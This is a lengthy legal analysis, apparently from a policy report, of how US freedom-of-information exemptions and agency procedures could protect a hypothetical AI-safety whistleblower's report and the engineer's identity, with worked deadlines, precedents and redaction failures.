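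The report is arguably commercial because a frontier model is a product, and the way a company tests it affects when it can go on sale and who will buy it. In *Critical Mass* the courts accepted that nuclear safety reports were commercial because their release could materially affect the "commercial fortunes" of the utilities that ran the plants. A judge in 2021 reached the same result for a monitor's findings on a bank's compliance with money-laundering rules. Evidence of wrongdoing can also be commercial, since a judge in 1989 accepted as commercial an investigative report on allegations that a contractor had overcharged the government. A company could also cite *United Technologies Corp. v. United States Department of Defense* (2010), in which Judge Henderson agreed with two defence contractors in the aircraft business that the government had misapplied Exemption 4 when it decided to release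 its evaluations of their quality control.

The argument against treating such a report as commercial starts from the D.C. Circuit's 2023 ruling on the suppliers of execution drugs, which required information to be commercial in itself. That requirement is hard to reconcile with the reasoning about commercial fortunes in *Critical Mass*. The sentence "the company skipped a required test" contains no price, customer or production method, and a company would want to hide it mainly because of how people would react.

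Several trial courts have made this distinction in cases about misconduct and accidents. As Varadarajan notes, the judge in the Volkswagen case held that training materials, disciplinary processes and "internal analysis of misconduct" were not commercial. A judge in 1998 said the same of medical emergencies on airline flights, which were chance events even though they happened during a commercial operation. In 2013 a Washington judge considered reports that the drug companies Pfizer and Purdue had to file under agreements with the government. She rejected the idea that a company has a commercial interest in every record about its business, and added that damage to its reputation does not make a record commercial.

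The second argument looks stronger for the bare fact of a skipped test than for the details around it. If part (a) said that managers skipped the test to meet an unannounced launch date, an agency could probably black out the date as commercial, but would have trouble justifying removing the whole sentence. Test results are a closer call, because they describe what the product does.

### What the company has already published

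Developers often publish a system card with a new model, describing its abilities and safety tests. A fact in the card is public, so the agency cannot treat it as confidential when it also appears in a leaked table.

The agency has to check whether the specific information in the report is already public. In 2022 a California judge let the Marine Corps treat a user guide as confidential even though a patent contained general information about the same technology. By that reasoning, a model card stating that a model "can assist with some biological tasks" would not prevent the agency from withholding a table of scores for each task. If the card gave the scores for three of ten tasks, the agency should release those three rows unless another exemption applies, and consider the other seven separately.

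A requester could make a broader argument based on the Supreme Court's test, which asks whether the owner "customarily and actually" keeps information private. If a developer publishes biological test results for every model and leaves out only the alarming ones, it has actually kept those private, but it's harder to say that it customarily keeps such results private. The developer would answer that its custom is to publish summaries, not full tables. A judge might accept either view, and the developer's previous cards would be the best evidence.

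Sometimes the card contradicts the report. If the published card states that the company completed every required test, the fact that it skipped one is still unpublished, so the card does not end any confidentiality that fact had. The contradiction makes the public's interest in part (a) much greater, but Exemption 4 has no provision for weighing that interest.

An accidental release by the government is different from a company's own publication. In 1993 a judge in Oregon temporarily barred a requester from disclosing a secret chemical formula that the government had released by mistake. An agency that makes such a mistake should act quickly, because it may still be able to limit the damage.

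### Proving secrecy without contacting the company

The simplest way for an agency to learn whether a company keeps a document private is to ask the company, but the question could reveal that someone has given the agency a copy. The Department of Justice's guidance lets agencies rely on other evidence and cites the trial in *Argus Leader* as an example. Representatives of three store chains and an officer of a grocers' association testified there about the industry's practices, and the Department of Agriculture offered no specific evidence about the other retailers.

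For an AI report, an agency could ask people at other developers or at a trade association how companies normally handle training methods, without mentioning the report. LawAI notes that technology companies often require employees to sign broad nondisclosure agreements, which is further evidence that they keep such material private.

Industry custom alone isn't enough, because under the Supreme Court's description the owner must also "actually" treat the information as private. A "confidential" stamp, a restricted distribution list or a notice on an internal page in the documents is evidence of how the company treated the information. It isn't conclusive, because a company can't make information exempt just by saying so. According to a Department of Justice case summary, an appeals court rejected an arrangement that would have automatically exempted whatever a company gave the Equal Employment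 Opportunity Commission.

The agency then has to present its evidence in a form the judge will accept. In 2022 one Washington judge accepted a sworn statement by the Export-Import Bank about its long experience dealing with the businesses concerned. Later that year, the judge who rejected the Department of Agriculture's impressions of an industry also refused to consider a letter and an email from a third party who had not offered to testify. An AI agency should therefore have an official with first-hand experience of developers' practices sign the declaration, and get sworn statements from outsiders instead of quoting their emails. Even so, a judge may insist on hearing from the owner, as the Army found with its copyright holders.

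### The sample report, part by part

The results in the table are predictions based on the assumptions that the company kept all five parts private, that no part has appeared in a system card or research paper, and that the agency did not warn of publication.

| Part | Likely result under Exemption 4 | Main reason | How sure one can be |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Statement that the company skipped a required safety test | Release, after removing any commercial detail such as a launch date | The failure is conduct, and embarrassment does not make it commercial | Fairly sure, though older safety cases point the other way |
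| (b) Table of dangerous-capability results | Withhold at least in part | The results describe the performance of a product for sale | Moderately sure; much depends on what the company usually publishes |
| (c) Prompts that drew out the capability | Could go either way | The prompts may belong to a valuable private test set, or have no commercial use | Unsure |
| (d) Description of the training method | Withhold | It describes how the company makes its product, and competitors could copy it | Very sure |
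| (e) Internal messages with names | Withhold business details and requests for legal advice, but not names | Names are not commercial in themselves | Fairly sure about names, less so about the messages |

Part (d) fits even the narrow definition of a trade secret. If a judge doubted that a model sold as an online service counts as goods made for trade, the agency could still withhold the method as confidential commercial information.

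Part (b) can probably be withheld only by the second route. In 1983 the D.C. Circuit held that health and safety data from clinical studies were not trade secrets, because their connection with production was "tangential at best". A California court accepted "compliance testing" of a heart catheter as a trade secret in 1999, so a company might still try the trade-secret argument. The air-bag case is a better guide. Public Citizen's *Center for Auto Safety v. NHTSA (I)* explains that the court went on to find the information confidential unless the requester could show that manufacturers customarily disclosed it.

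An agency also has to consider whether removing the company's name would make part (b) safe to release. Robinson observed in the plywood case that much commercial information is confidential only because readers can link it to a particular business, and is mere statistics otherwise. There are so few frontier developers that readers may be able to identify the company even without its name. The agency would have to explain which details would let an informed reader do so.

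Part (c) depends on who wrote the prompts and why. If the company's staff developed them at some expense for a private test, publication might spoil the test and help competitors build similar ones. If a university researcher found them, the agency must deal with a 1974 ruling that a noncommercial scientist's research design is neither a trade secret nor commercial information, because the scientist is not in business.

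Part (e) needs a message-by-message review. In 2017 a judge let the Department of Labor withhold a company email that carried a privilege label and expressly asked for legal advice, but refused the same protection for a reply that had merely been copied to a lawyer. Protection for the people named in the messages comes mostly from other exemptions.

### Dangerous pages with no commercial value

Exemption 4 protects hazardous information only if it is also valuable business information. It therefore covers the training method in part (d), but not the prompts in part (c) if nobody can make money from them.

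To meet the foreseeable-harm requirement under *Seife*, an agency has to show harm to commercial or financial interests, so the possibility that a reader could use the prompts to make a pathogen more dangerous would not count. If an official described that danger as a threat to the company's sales, a judge in Washington would probably reject the argument, given the execution-drug ruling.

Exemption 4 doesn't cover some hazardous information, even when a company cares about keeping it secret. The results of an agency's own experiments may not count as information obtained from a person. A company can also stop defending the secrecy of its information. After the air-bag ruling, the parties settled and the agency agreed to disclose several categories of information. A similar settlement over an AI report could make hazardous details public.

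An agency that wants to withhold part (c) because of how readers could use it therefore needs a different exemption. It should identify that exemption before a request triggers FOIA's 20-day deadline to respond.

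## Other federal grounds for withholding a report

An official who cannot use Exemption 4 to withhold the dangerous prompts or the names in a whistleblower's report can consider other FOIA exemptions. Exemption 7 covers law enforcement records, Exemption 1 covers classified information, and Exemption 3 covers information made confidential by another federal statute. Under the FOIA statute, if a requester sues over any of these exemptions, the judge decides the question afresh and may read the disputed pages in private.

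### When a safety agency's files are law enforcement records

Exemption 7 applies to "records or information compiled for law enforcement purposes", but only if release would cause one of six listed harms. An agency therefore has to show that it compiled a record for such purposes before it can argue about harm.

Courts read "law enforcement" broadly. According to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 7*, a guide to the case law up to March 2023, the phrase covers civil and regulatory enforcement as well as criminal. It also covers enforcement of state and foreign law, so FBI laboratory tests for local police have qualified. A federal agency that helped California investigate a breach of SB 53 could argue that its file qualifies too.

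Whether an agency can withhold a report under Exemption 7 depends heavily on the kind of agency it is. The FBI mainly enforces criminal law, so in the D.C. Circuit it needs to show only a rational connection between the records and its enforcement duties. In several other circuits its investigative files qualify automatically. Courts are more sceptical of an agency that mixes enforcement with other work. In 2021 the Tenth Circuit asked whether an office that enforces federal law had collected the information, and whether that office used it to enforce the law. OSHA's records met the Fifth Circuit's test in 2002 because the agency had a statutory mandate to inspect workplaces, question employees and cite employers. An agency with no law enforcement powers generally cannot use Exemption 7, according to FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 7*. A federal institute that only tests models and writes voluntary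 standards would therefore have trouble using it to withhold the engineer's report, although that institute may be the office best able to understand the report.

A report can qualify even if the agency never asked for it. The Department of Justice cites a 1995 case in which an unsigned, unsolicited letter qualified because the Social Security Administration had used it to open a criminal investigation. In 2002 a judge in Maryland accepted letters from citizens who doubted that an organisation was obeying the tax laws. But an agency that files the engineer's report as background reading on AI risk has a weak claim. In 2018 a judge in Washington rejected an Exemption 7 claim because the agency had given no specific law enforcement purpose for the record. The receiving official should therefore write down at intake which law the company may have broken.

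The Supreme Court held in 1989 that information gathered for another purpose can become a law enforcement record if the government compiles it for law enforcement before invoking the exemption. Information that already qualifies keeps its status when copied into a different kind of file, and the Second Circuit held in 2022 that it may keep that status after moving to an agency with no law enforcement role. A technical office could therefore refer the report to an enforcement agency, but not just to defeat a records request, because the D.C. Circuit rejects law enforcement purposes that are a pretext.

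### Open investigations

Exemption 7(A) covers records whose release "could reasonably be expected to interfere with enforcement proceedings". Until 1986 an agency had to show that release "would" interfere, according to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 7(A)*.

The likely interference from releasing an AI report is that the company would learn what investigators know. FTC officials described this problem to GAO when discussing nondisclosure agreements that require employees to tell their employer about any contact with law enforcement. That notice lets the company prepare focused answers and shape its testimony. A copy of the engineer's report would do the same, and part (a), the single page about the skipped test, might be enough on its own.

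Exemption 7(A) can cover all five parts of the sample report, whatever their commercial value, but only temporarily. Once the agency has closed the case and expects no further proceedings, releasing the report can't interfere with enforcement, and a requester can ask again. An agency that ignored the warning and never planned to investigate can't use 7(A) either. That is good for the public, since a requester would most want to uncover this inaction.

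### Names

Exemption 7(C) covers law enforcement records whose release "could reasonably be expected to constitute an unwarranted invasion of personal privacy". Exemption 6 offers similar protection for other files, but its test is stricter because the invasion must be "clearly unwarranted". An agency with no enforcement powers can therefore use Exemption 6 to black out the names in part (e).

Under both exemptions, the agency weighs a person's privacy against the public interest in disclosure. In a 1989 case about FBI criminal history records, the Supreme Court held that the only public interest that counts is learning what the government is doing. A requester would learn almost nothing about that from the name of a colleague copied into an internal message. A requester who alleges that officials ignored the warning has a better argument, but in 2004 the Court required such requesters to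 produce evidence that would lead a reasonable person to believe the alleged impropriety might have occurred.

The company can't use Exemption 7(C) to avoid embarrassment, because the Supreme Court held in *FCC v. AT&T* (2011) that corporations have no "personal privacy" under it.

### Confidential sources and the Landano case

Exemption 7(D) protects the identity of a confidential source. It also protects the information the source supplied if a criminal law enforcement authority compiled the record during a criminal investigation, or if an agency compiled it during a lawful national security intelligence investigation.

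The choice of recipient is therefore very important. If the engineer gives all 12 pages to the FBI for a criminal investigation, under a promise of confidentiality, the FBI may be able to withhold every page as information from a confidential source. A civil regulator that made the same promise could use 7(D) only for details that might identify the engineer.

The leading case on who counts as a confidential source is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States Department of Justice et al. v. Landano* (1993). A New Jersey court had convicted Vincent Landano of murdering a police officer during a robbery linked to a motorcycle gang. Landano said that prosecutors had hidden evidence that would have helped his defence, and he asked the FBI for its files. The FBI released several hundred pages and withheld several hundred more. It argued that courts should presume that everyone who gives the FBI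 information in a criminal investigation is a confidential source, and did not try to show that agents had promised anyone secrecy.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for a unanimous Court, rejected the presumption. It would have applied equally to a paid informant inside a criminal organisation and a telephone company that hands over its records. Requesters would also have found it almost impossible to rebut, since they rarely know anything about the source.

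A source is confidential if they understood that the FBI would reveal what they said only as far as law enforcement required. O'Connor also rejected Landano's argument for the opposite extreme, that a source is confidential only if nobody will ever learn of their cooperation, because neither agents nor sources can know at the time of an interview whether the case will go to trial. The exemption can therefore apply even if the engineer might later have to testify.

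Without an express promise, the government must point to circumstances that imply one, such as the nature of the crime and the source's relation to it. O'Connor gave the examples of paid informants and witnesses to a gang-related murder. She also cited lower court decisions that relied on such factors, including one about prison guards and inmates who informed on guards accused of beating another inmate.

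The engineer's position is closer to the prison case than to the gang murder, because the guards were also informing on people they worked with. But the guards risked reprisals inside a prison, while the engineer mainly risks losing a job and not finding another in the field. *Landano* does not settle whether that risk is a reason to expect confidentiality, though a judge could well accept that it is, particularly if only six people knew about the skipped test.

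An express promise of confidentiality avoids a dispute over whether one was implied. The Department of Justice quotes a 1994 Sixth Circuit decision that sources who received express assurances "are always 'confidential' for FOIA purposes". The FBI admitted in *Landano* that its agents did not discuss confidentiality with every source and did not always document the discussions they had, which is another reason for an agency to put its promise in writing when a report arrives.

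### Danger to life

Exemption 7(F) covers law enforcement records whose release "could reasonably be expected to endanger the life or physical safety of any individual". It is the best fit for part (c), the prompts that drew dangerous biological help from the model, because it does not require the information to have commercial value. It also does not require the agency to have obtained the information from someone else, so it could cover records of experiments that officials run themselves.

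In 2014 the D.C. Circuit applied Exemption 7 to maps showing which areas would flood if dams on the border with Mexico failed. A boundary and water commission held the maps, and the court accepted its statutory duty to promote dam safety as a law enforcement purpose. The following year, in a case about a government protocol for shutting down mobile phone networks in an emergency, the same court held that the agency did not have to name the people whom release would endanger. This reasoning fits information about a pathogen well, because no official could say in advance who would catch it.

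The prompts are still harder to justify withholding than the maps, because an attacker can use a flood map on its own but can use a prompt only with access to a model that responds to it. If the company has never released the model, or has since trained it to refuse, the agency must explain why publication would still endanger anyone. It might say that the same prompts work on other companies' models. Someone who has tested this should give the explanation, because a general statement that AI could help terrorists would probably not satisfy a judge.

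The greater difficulty is showing a law enforcement purpose. The dam commission could rely on a safety statute. An agency without a comparable duty for AI could be unable to use 7(F) to withhold even an extremely dangerous set of prompts.

### Classified information

Exemption 1 protects information that officials have properly classified under an executive order in the interest of national defence or foreign policy. Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, lets an authorised official classify information only if its release could damage national security in a way the official can identify or describe. The information must also concern a subject listed in the order, such as the development of weapons of mass destruction.

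The prompts in part (c) might meet both conditions. But the order applies only to information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls, which excludes most private laboratory material. The company wrote its training documents for its own use. An agency that receives a copy can restrict access to it, but the order defines "control" as the originating agency's power to regulate access to information, and no agency originated these documents. The result would be different if the company had run the tests under a defence contract. Officials may also be able to classify their own assessment of how much the prompts would help someone build a weapon.

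Information about the design of nuclear weapons is an exception to this rule, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts it even when a private person produced it.

Under the order, officials may not classify part (a), or any other information, to conceal violations of law, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. If an agency waits until after a FOIA request to classify information, it must do so document by document, under the direction of a senior official.

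The U.S. Code also bars intelligence agencies from releasing any record, classified or not, under FOIA to a foreign government or its representative.

### Statutes that keep information secret

Under Exemption 3, an agency can withhold what another federal statute exempts from disclosure. That statute must leave the agency no discretion over withholding, set particular criteria for withholding, or refer to particular types of material to be withheld. A statute enacted after the OPEN FOIA Act of 2009 must also specifically cite Exemption 3, according to the text reproduced by the Department of Justice. A new law that only called AI safety reports "confidential" would therefore not be enough.

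Congress added the citation rule because secrecy provisions had multiplied. The Congressional Research Service's *The Freedom of Information Act and Nondisclosure Provisions in Other Federal Laws* (2010) describes widespread concern that agencies would withhold information that needed to be shared. The rule makes Congress state its intention openly. The Department of Justice notes that agencies must also list in their annual FOIA reports the Exemption 3 statutes they have relied on.

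The securities whistleblower provision, 15 U.S.C. 78u-6(h)(2), which Congress passed in 2010, forbids the SEC and its staff to disclose any information "which could reasonably be expected to reveal the identity of a whistleblower". This covers more than names. If only two people could open the training documents in part (d), the SEC could withhold that part because it could identify the engineer, without having to prove that it is a trade secret. SEC officials told GAO that they also do not publish the total sanctions that came from whistleblowers' tips, because readers could use the figure to work out which cases began with a tip.

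The provision has several exceptions:

- The SEC may disclose identifying information in accordance with the Privacy Act, which governs federal records about individuals.
- The ban ends when the law requires disclosure to a defendant or respondent in a public proceeding brought by the SEC or the Attorney General.
- The Attorney General may present the evidence to a grand jury, or share it with potential witnesses or defendants during a criminal investigation.
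- The SEC may share the information with certain other authorities, including state regulators and foreign police, if it decides that this is necessary to carry out the securities laws and protect investors. American recipients must keep it confidential under the same rules, while foreign ones give whatever assurances the SEC thinks appropriate.

The provision states twice that it is an Exemption 3 statute, but both times it cites subparagraph (b)(3)(B) of FOIA. Before 2009 that subparagraph contained the test about criteria and types of material, and it now contains the citation rule. Congress seems to have used the old numbering. A court would probably accept the citation because it still refers to part of Exemption 3, but anyone who copies the clause into a new bill should correct it.

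The provision's main weakness for AI reports is that it protects only people who report possible securities violations, such as a company misleading investors about its safety testing, and who do so in the manner the SEC prescribes. According to the SEC's *Whistleblower Awards and Protections*, the agency treats all tips as nonpublic, but people who want the additional protection should answer "yes" to a question about joining the whistleblower program. The provision also doesn't protect dangerous prompts that do not help to identify anyone. Protecting those would require a statute about hazardous information itself. Some AI bills would create an Exemption 3 statute for reports.

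### Permission to withhold and the duty to withhold

FOIA's exemptions allow an agency to withhold a record but do not require it to, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979). The car maker had tried to stop a defence agency from releasing reports about the company's workforce. The Court held that FOIA does not bar disclosure, so a company cannot sue under it to enforce an exemption, though it can sue under general administrative law if the release would break another statute. An agency could therefore choose to publish part (a) during an investigation, even though 7(A) would let it refuse.

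A duty to keep a report confidential has to come from a law other than FOIA. The securities provision imposes one on the SEC. The Privacy Act generally bars an agency from releasing covered records about a person without their consent unless FOIA requires it, but the act protects only US citizens and permanent residents. An engineer on a work visa has to rely on the agency's willingness to use FOIA's privacy exemptions or on a promise of confidentiality.

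The Trade Secrets Act creates the duty to keep company secrets confidential. It covers federal officers and employees, people acting for the Federal Housing Finance Agency, and certain Justice Department agents in antitrust investigations, according to the text in *Disclosure of confidential information generally* from TRAC, a group that compiles federal enforcement data. NASA's *Disclosure of Confidential Information* shows that the Act also covers private-sector employees assigned to an agency, which could include a specialist on loan from an AI company. It does not cover state officials.

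The act forbids these people to disclose trade secrets, business processes and certain financial data that they learn through their work, unless the law authorises disclosure. Offenders face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and must lose their federal job. If FOIA requires release because no exemption applies, the disclosure is authorised by law and the official commits no crime. If Exemption 4 applies to the training method in part (d), the agency may withhold it, and the act will usually require it to do so. An official who published a dangerous prompt with no business value might not violate the act, so the prompts in part (c) may lack this protection.

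Prosecutions appear to be rare. TRAC counted two under the act in part of fiscal 2026, in a federal workforce of about two million. The act covers several kinds of business and financial information, so those two may not have involved a technical secret. The risk of losing their job probably deters most officials more than the risk of prosecution.

### The strongest remaining ground for each part

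The table omits Exemption 4 and applies only to reports sent to civil agencies other than the SEC. While an investigation is open, 7(A) could cover any of the five parts, so the second column gives the best ground after the investigation closes.

| Part | Strongest ground if the agency enforces a relevant law | If the agency enforces no law |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Statement that the company skipped a required safety test | 7(D), but only for details that would identify the engineer | Exemption 6, for identifying details only |
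| (b) Table of dangerous-capability results | 7(F), if the scores themselves would help someone cause harm, which is doubtful | Probably none |
| (c) Prompts that drew out the capability | 7(F), with evidence that the prompts still work | None, unless officials can classify them |
| (d) Description of the training method | 7(D), if access to the documents was narrow enough to identify the engineer | Exemption 6, on the same condition but with a weaker case |
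| (e) Internal messages with names | 7(C) for colleagues, and 7(D) for the engineer | Exemption 6 |

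## Answering a records request without exposing the employee

Suppose the Commerce Department's FOIA office receives a request for "all complaints about company X", possibly from company X itself, and the department's files include the engineer's 12-page report. Even if the office picks the right exemption for every page, it can still expose the engineer through the routine letters it sends while handling the request. A notice that it needs more time, a warning to the company or a count of the withheld pages may confirm that someone has reported.

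### Deadlines on paper and in practice

The office first logs the request. If processing it will take more than ten days, the office must give the requester a tracking number. Anyone can ask for the log under FOIA, so staff should record the requester's own words and add nothing about what they expect to find.

Under the U.S. Code, an agency has 20 working days to decide whether to comply with a records request. That period starts when the request reaches the right office, or at most ten days after it reaches any office designated to receive requests. The agency may pause the period once to ask the requester for information, and also when it needs to resolve a question about fees. It may add up to ten working days in "unusual circumstances", which means it needs to collect records from other sites, go through a very large volume of them, or consult another agency.

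In the table, Commerce takes the full extension and refuses the request on the last day. The requester appeals on the last day the statute guarantees, loses, and sues.

| Step | Time allowed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The request arrives | | Monday, January 4, 2027 |
| Decision on any plea for faster handling | 10 days | Thursday, January 14 |
| Decision on the request, or notice of an extension | 20 working days | Tuesday, February 2 |
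| Decision after an extension | 10 more working days | Wednesday, February 17 |
| Last guaranteed day to appeal | 90 days after the refusal | Tuesday, May 18 |
| Ruling on the appeal | 20 working days | Wednesday, June 16 |
| Government's answer in court, if the requester serves the lawsuit on June 28 | 30 days | Wednesday, July 28 |

Where the statute counts working days, these dates skip weekends and three federal holidays (January 18, February 15 and May 31). FOIA Wiki's *Government Shutdowns* reports that OGIS pointed out during the 2013 shutdown that the statute makes no exception for shutdowns or snowstorms, so an agency shouldn't assume that a closure extends its deadline.

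Many agencies miss these deadlines. At the end of fiscal 2025 they had 339,671 overdue requests, according to the Department of Justice. Simple requests took 49 days on average and appeals took 94. The backlog of appeals more than doubled to 11,652, while full-time FOIA staff across the government fell from 5,628 to 4,823. At the Department of Energy, overdue requests rose from 1,629 to 2,277 in a year, NOTUS reported.

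Delay can increase the engineer's risk of exposure, even though nothing is released in the meantime. If Commerce misses the February 2 deadline without sending an extension notice, the requester can sue the next day without appealing first. A lawsuit puts the report in front of more people and forces the agency to describe it in writing.

### Refusing to confirm or deny

Before replying to the requester, the office has to decide whether to admit that the report exists. A reply that neither confirms nor denies that records exist is called a Glomar response. The name comes from the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, a ship in a classified CIA project. When a journalist asked for records of the CIA's attempts to keep the story out of the news, the agency gave what OGIS (2024) describes as the first such reply. Courts now accept a Glomar response if confirming or denying that records exist would itself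 cause a harm covered by a FOIA exemption. According to FOIA Wiki, an agency that defends one in court must file a public affidavit explaining its reasons in as much detail as possible.

The most useful precedent for whistleblower reports is a tax case in which the IRS refused to say whether it had whistleblower records. The Montgomerys, a couple who had been in a dispute with the IRS over partnership investments, had requested the records under FOIA. The D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal, according to Procedurally Taxing's *DC Circuit Blesses IRS’ Glomar Defense In Long Running FOIA Dispute*. If the IRS refused to answer only when it had such records, and otherwise said it had none, "savvy requesters" would treat every refusal as a yes. They might then work out who the informant was if there were few candidates.

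Commerce would therefore have to give the same answer about every AI developer, including those nobody has reported. It should adopt this policy before the first request arrives, since adopting it the week after a request about company X would reveal that someone had reported X.

A Glomar response can also be too broad. The animal-rights group PETA asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for records of its investigations into complaints about three named researchers at Auburn University. The D.C. Circuit (2014) let NIH refuse to say whether it had investigated the three, even though the university's lawyer had already told PETA that its activities had "resulted in an investigation by NIH". But the court rejected a blanket refusal, because the request also covered records that would not necessarily reveal an investigation of the researchers (Department of Justice, *People for the Ethical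 Treatment of Animals v. NIH*, 2014). NIH had to search for those records.

A request for "all complaints about company X" is just as broad. It covers letters from customers, which don't point to an insider. Commerce would do better to process those normally and refuse to confirm or deny only whether it holds reports from the company's employees. It would also need an exemption that justifies that refusal. An enforcement agency could rely on the protection for confidential sources. An agency without enforcement powers would have to use Exemption 6 and argue that merely confirming or denying that such reports exist would invade an individual's privacy, which is harder to show when the request names nobody.

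A denial letter without a Glomar response can reveal nearly as much as the records. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission refused a request for subpoenas to two cryptocurrency businesses, Bitfinex and Tether. According to CoinDesk's *CFTC Denies FOIA Request for Bitfinex and Tether Subpoenas*, its letter cited possible interference with law enforcement and the exemption that protects confidential sources. A representative then said the commission could not confirm or deny any investigation, but anyone who looked up the exemptions could guess that there was one.

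Criminal investigators have a stronger option, called an exclusion. If the subject of a possible criminal case doesn't know about the investigation, and revealing that records exist could interfere with it, the agency may treat the records as outside FOIA and reply as if it had none. Agencies used FOIA's three exclusions only 75 times in fiscal 2025, including 33 times by the SEC.

A Glomar response keeps the public from learning that the agency received a warning, so requesters can't ask why nobody acted on it. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press notes that agencies generally don't report how often they give these responses. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether agencies overuse them. The case for a Glomar response is strong while few people could have written the report and the company doesn't know about it, but it is much weaker once the agency has taken public action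 on the same facts.

### Search, review and consultation

If the agency does not give a Glomar response, it must make reasonable efforts to search its files, including electronic ones. One or two officials who already have access should do the search, because emailing 40 colleagues to ask whether they have "the whistleblower report on company X" would reveal to all of them that there is one.

The reviewer then has to separate what the agency must release from what it may withhold. FOIA requires reasonable steps to do this, so the agency can't withhold part (a), the page about the skipped test, just because it arrived with part (d), the training method. After marking each page, the reviewer should read everything the agency would release in one sitting, as a manager at company X would. A phrase like "at Thursday's meeting" could help a manager who remembers who was there identify the engineer.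 The engineer knows these details better than any official, so the agency should ask the engineer about them if it has a safe way to do so.

A refusal must normally include an estimate of how much the agency is withholding. An estimate such as "11 of 12 pages" would help the company identify the employee, because the company could compare the number with its printing and download records. The statute lets the agency omit the estimate if it would harm an interest that the exemption protects, and the agency has good reason to omit it here.

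Commerce may need another agency's opinion on the biological prompts in part (c). Agencies received 8,117 such consultations in fiscal 2025, and 4,124 were pending at the end of the year. Commerce should send only part (c), because the other agency doesn't need the internal messages in part (e). If Commerce extends its deadline, the extension notice must state the reason for the delay. A notice that mentions consulting a biodefence office suggests both that a report exists and what it is about, so Commerce would then have trouble defending a Glomar response.

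### Whether to tell the company

President Reagan's Executive Order 12,600 (Reagan Library, 1987) requires agencies to notify the submitter of confidential commercial information if they may have to release it. The submitter can object, and an agency that overrules the objection must explain why in writing. The Department of Justice explained at the time that the order rests on the principle that businesses should be heard before an agency decides. This process works well when a company gave the government its own documents, but when an employee sent them, notifying the company reveals that there was a leak.

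Commerce's rule, in eCFR's *Confidential commercial information*, gives a submitter seven working days to object, or ten if it asks for more time. If company X received the department's notice on January 11, its objection would be due on January 21, and the department would treat silence as consent. If Commerce overruled the objection and the company received that decision on February 3, the department could release the pages on February 12, and the company would have until then to go to court. Commerce must also tell the requester that it is consulting a submitter, so the requester too would learn that the department has commercially sensitive records.

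The company may not count as the submitter. The executive order defines the term as a person or entity "who provides" the information, which on a plain reading means the engineer. Commerce's rule covers anyone from whom it obtains information "directly or indirectly", which could include a company whose documents arrived through an employee. One federal foundation's rule, in eCFR's *Special procedures for confidential commercial information*, also requires a "proprietary interest" in the information, which would exclude the engineer. Under the Labor Department's rule, also in the eCFR, staff must write to the submitter at "the address indicated on the records", which on a leaked company memo could be the company's address.

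The safest choice for the engineer is for the agency to withhold the commercial parts and notify nobody. The order and both departments' rules let the agency skip notice when it decides not to disclose the information. The company loses little because its secrets are not released. But without the company's evidence, the agency must prove confidentiality from industry practice and the documents themselves. The agency can also release part (a) without notice if it concludes that nothing left on the page is commercial, but if it is wrong, the company will find out too late to object.

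Commerce could instead send the company a vague notice. Its rule lets it describe the records rather than send copies, and a description such as "information about the safety testing of your models" reveals little about the source. This gives the company a chance to object, but a company that never submitted any such information will know that someone else did. A vague notice makes more sense if the company has also given Commerce similar documents itself.

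Waiting may be better than either. If investigators will soon question company X about the skipped test anyway, a notice sent afterwards reveals much less. FOIA deadlines leave little time to wait, but the agency can ask the requester to agree to a later date.

The agency could also treat the engineer as the submitter and so hear from the person who knows which details are identifying. But it should not follow the standard procedure. Commerce sends notices by certified mail or similar means, which could be risky for someone in a shared home, and the submitter's written reply may itself be open to a FOIA request.

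On balance, agencies should withhold records without notifying the company by default, and notify it only if they seriously intend to release something with commercial value. The company then has an interest in being heard, and an agency that doesn't consult it risks publishing a trade secret by mistake.

This default may fail if the requester sues. Commerce's exception for withheld information covers the notices it sends before a release, but not its separate duty to "promptly notify the submitter" of a lawsuit. The Labor Department's rule has the same gap. If company X counts as the submitter, a requester could therefore make the agency notify the company just by filing suit. The executive order itself waives all its notice requirements for information that the agency has decided to withhold, so an agency expecting AI reports could rewrite its rule to match.

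### Two kinds of lawsuit

A company that learns of a planned release can bring a reverse-FOIA suit. Since *Chrysler v. Brown* in 1979, companies have had to bring these suits under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging federal agencies' decisions. They typically argue that the information falls under Exemption 4 and that the Trade Secrets Act therefore forbids officials to release it. The defence contractors in *United Technologies* brought this kind of suit.

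The judge in a reverse-FOIA suit normally looks only at the material the agency had when it decided, and asks whether the decision was unlawful or arbitrary. Because the company has to prove its case from that material, it needs to put its evidence into its objection, and a company that never got a notice has no objection on file. These suits have probably become easier to win since *Argus Leader* ended the competitive-harm test. The agency's file may show how the documents arrived, which could expose the engineer, so government lawyers would have to ask the judge to seal that part.

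When a requester sues for withheld records, the agency has to justify withholding them. It usually does so with a Vaughn index, named after *Vaughn v. Rosen*, a 1973 D.C. Circuit case. In that case, a law professor had asked for government evaluations of how agencies managed their personnel. The court saw that requesters can't argue effectively about documents they haven't read, so it told the government to itemise what it was withholding and match each item to an exemption.

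A careless index of the withheld records could identify the engineer even if the agency releases none of them. An entry might read "email of December 10 from a safety-testing engineer, attaching a four-page description of the training method". A safer entry would be "correspondence from an individual, with technical attachments". The agency can give the judge the details privately, but the requester can't contest an explanation they can't see, so the public version should contain everything that doesn't point to the author. If the agency gives a valid Glomar response, it provides a public affidavit and no index.

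### How redaction fails

The Justice Department's release of its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein shows how badly redaction can fail. Congress ordered the release through a special statute, not FOIA, and told the department to protect victims. The department used 500 reviewers and published more than three million pages. The victims' lawyers say they gave it a list of 350 names on December 4, 2025, before the largest batch came out at the end of January. The Wall Street Journal checked 47 victims' full names and found 43 of them unredacted, some more than 100 times, according to To Vima's *Epstein files release exposes names of at least 43 victims*. The lawyers complained that officials had not even run a keyword search for the names.

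Some redactions in the Epstein-related files left the text underneath recoverable. In December 2025, social media users recovered text from a court filing by copying and pasting it, The Washington Times (2025) reported. Sisak, Neumeister and Marcelo (2026), in *Government says it's fixing thousands of documents in Epstein-related files*, reported that readers of the later batch could double-click some redactions to see the words underneath, and that reviewers had blacked out names in one copy of a document but left them visible in another. Fowler and Diaz (2026), in *Powerful people, random redactions*, found six versions of the same slide presentation, each with different information hidden. A reader could compare such copies to recover the hidden information.

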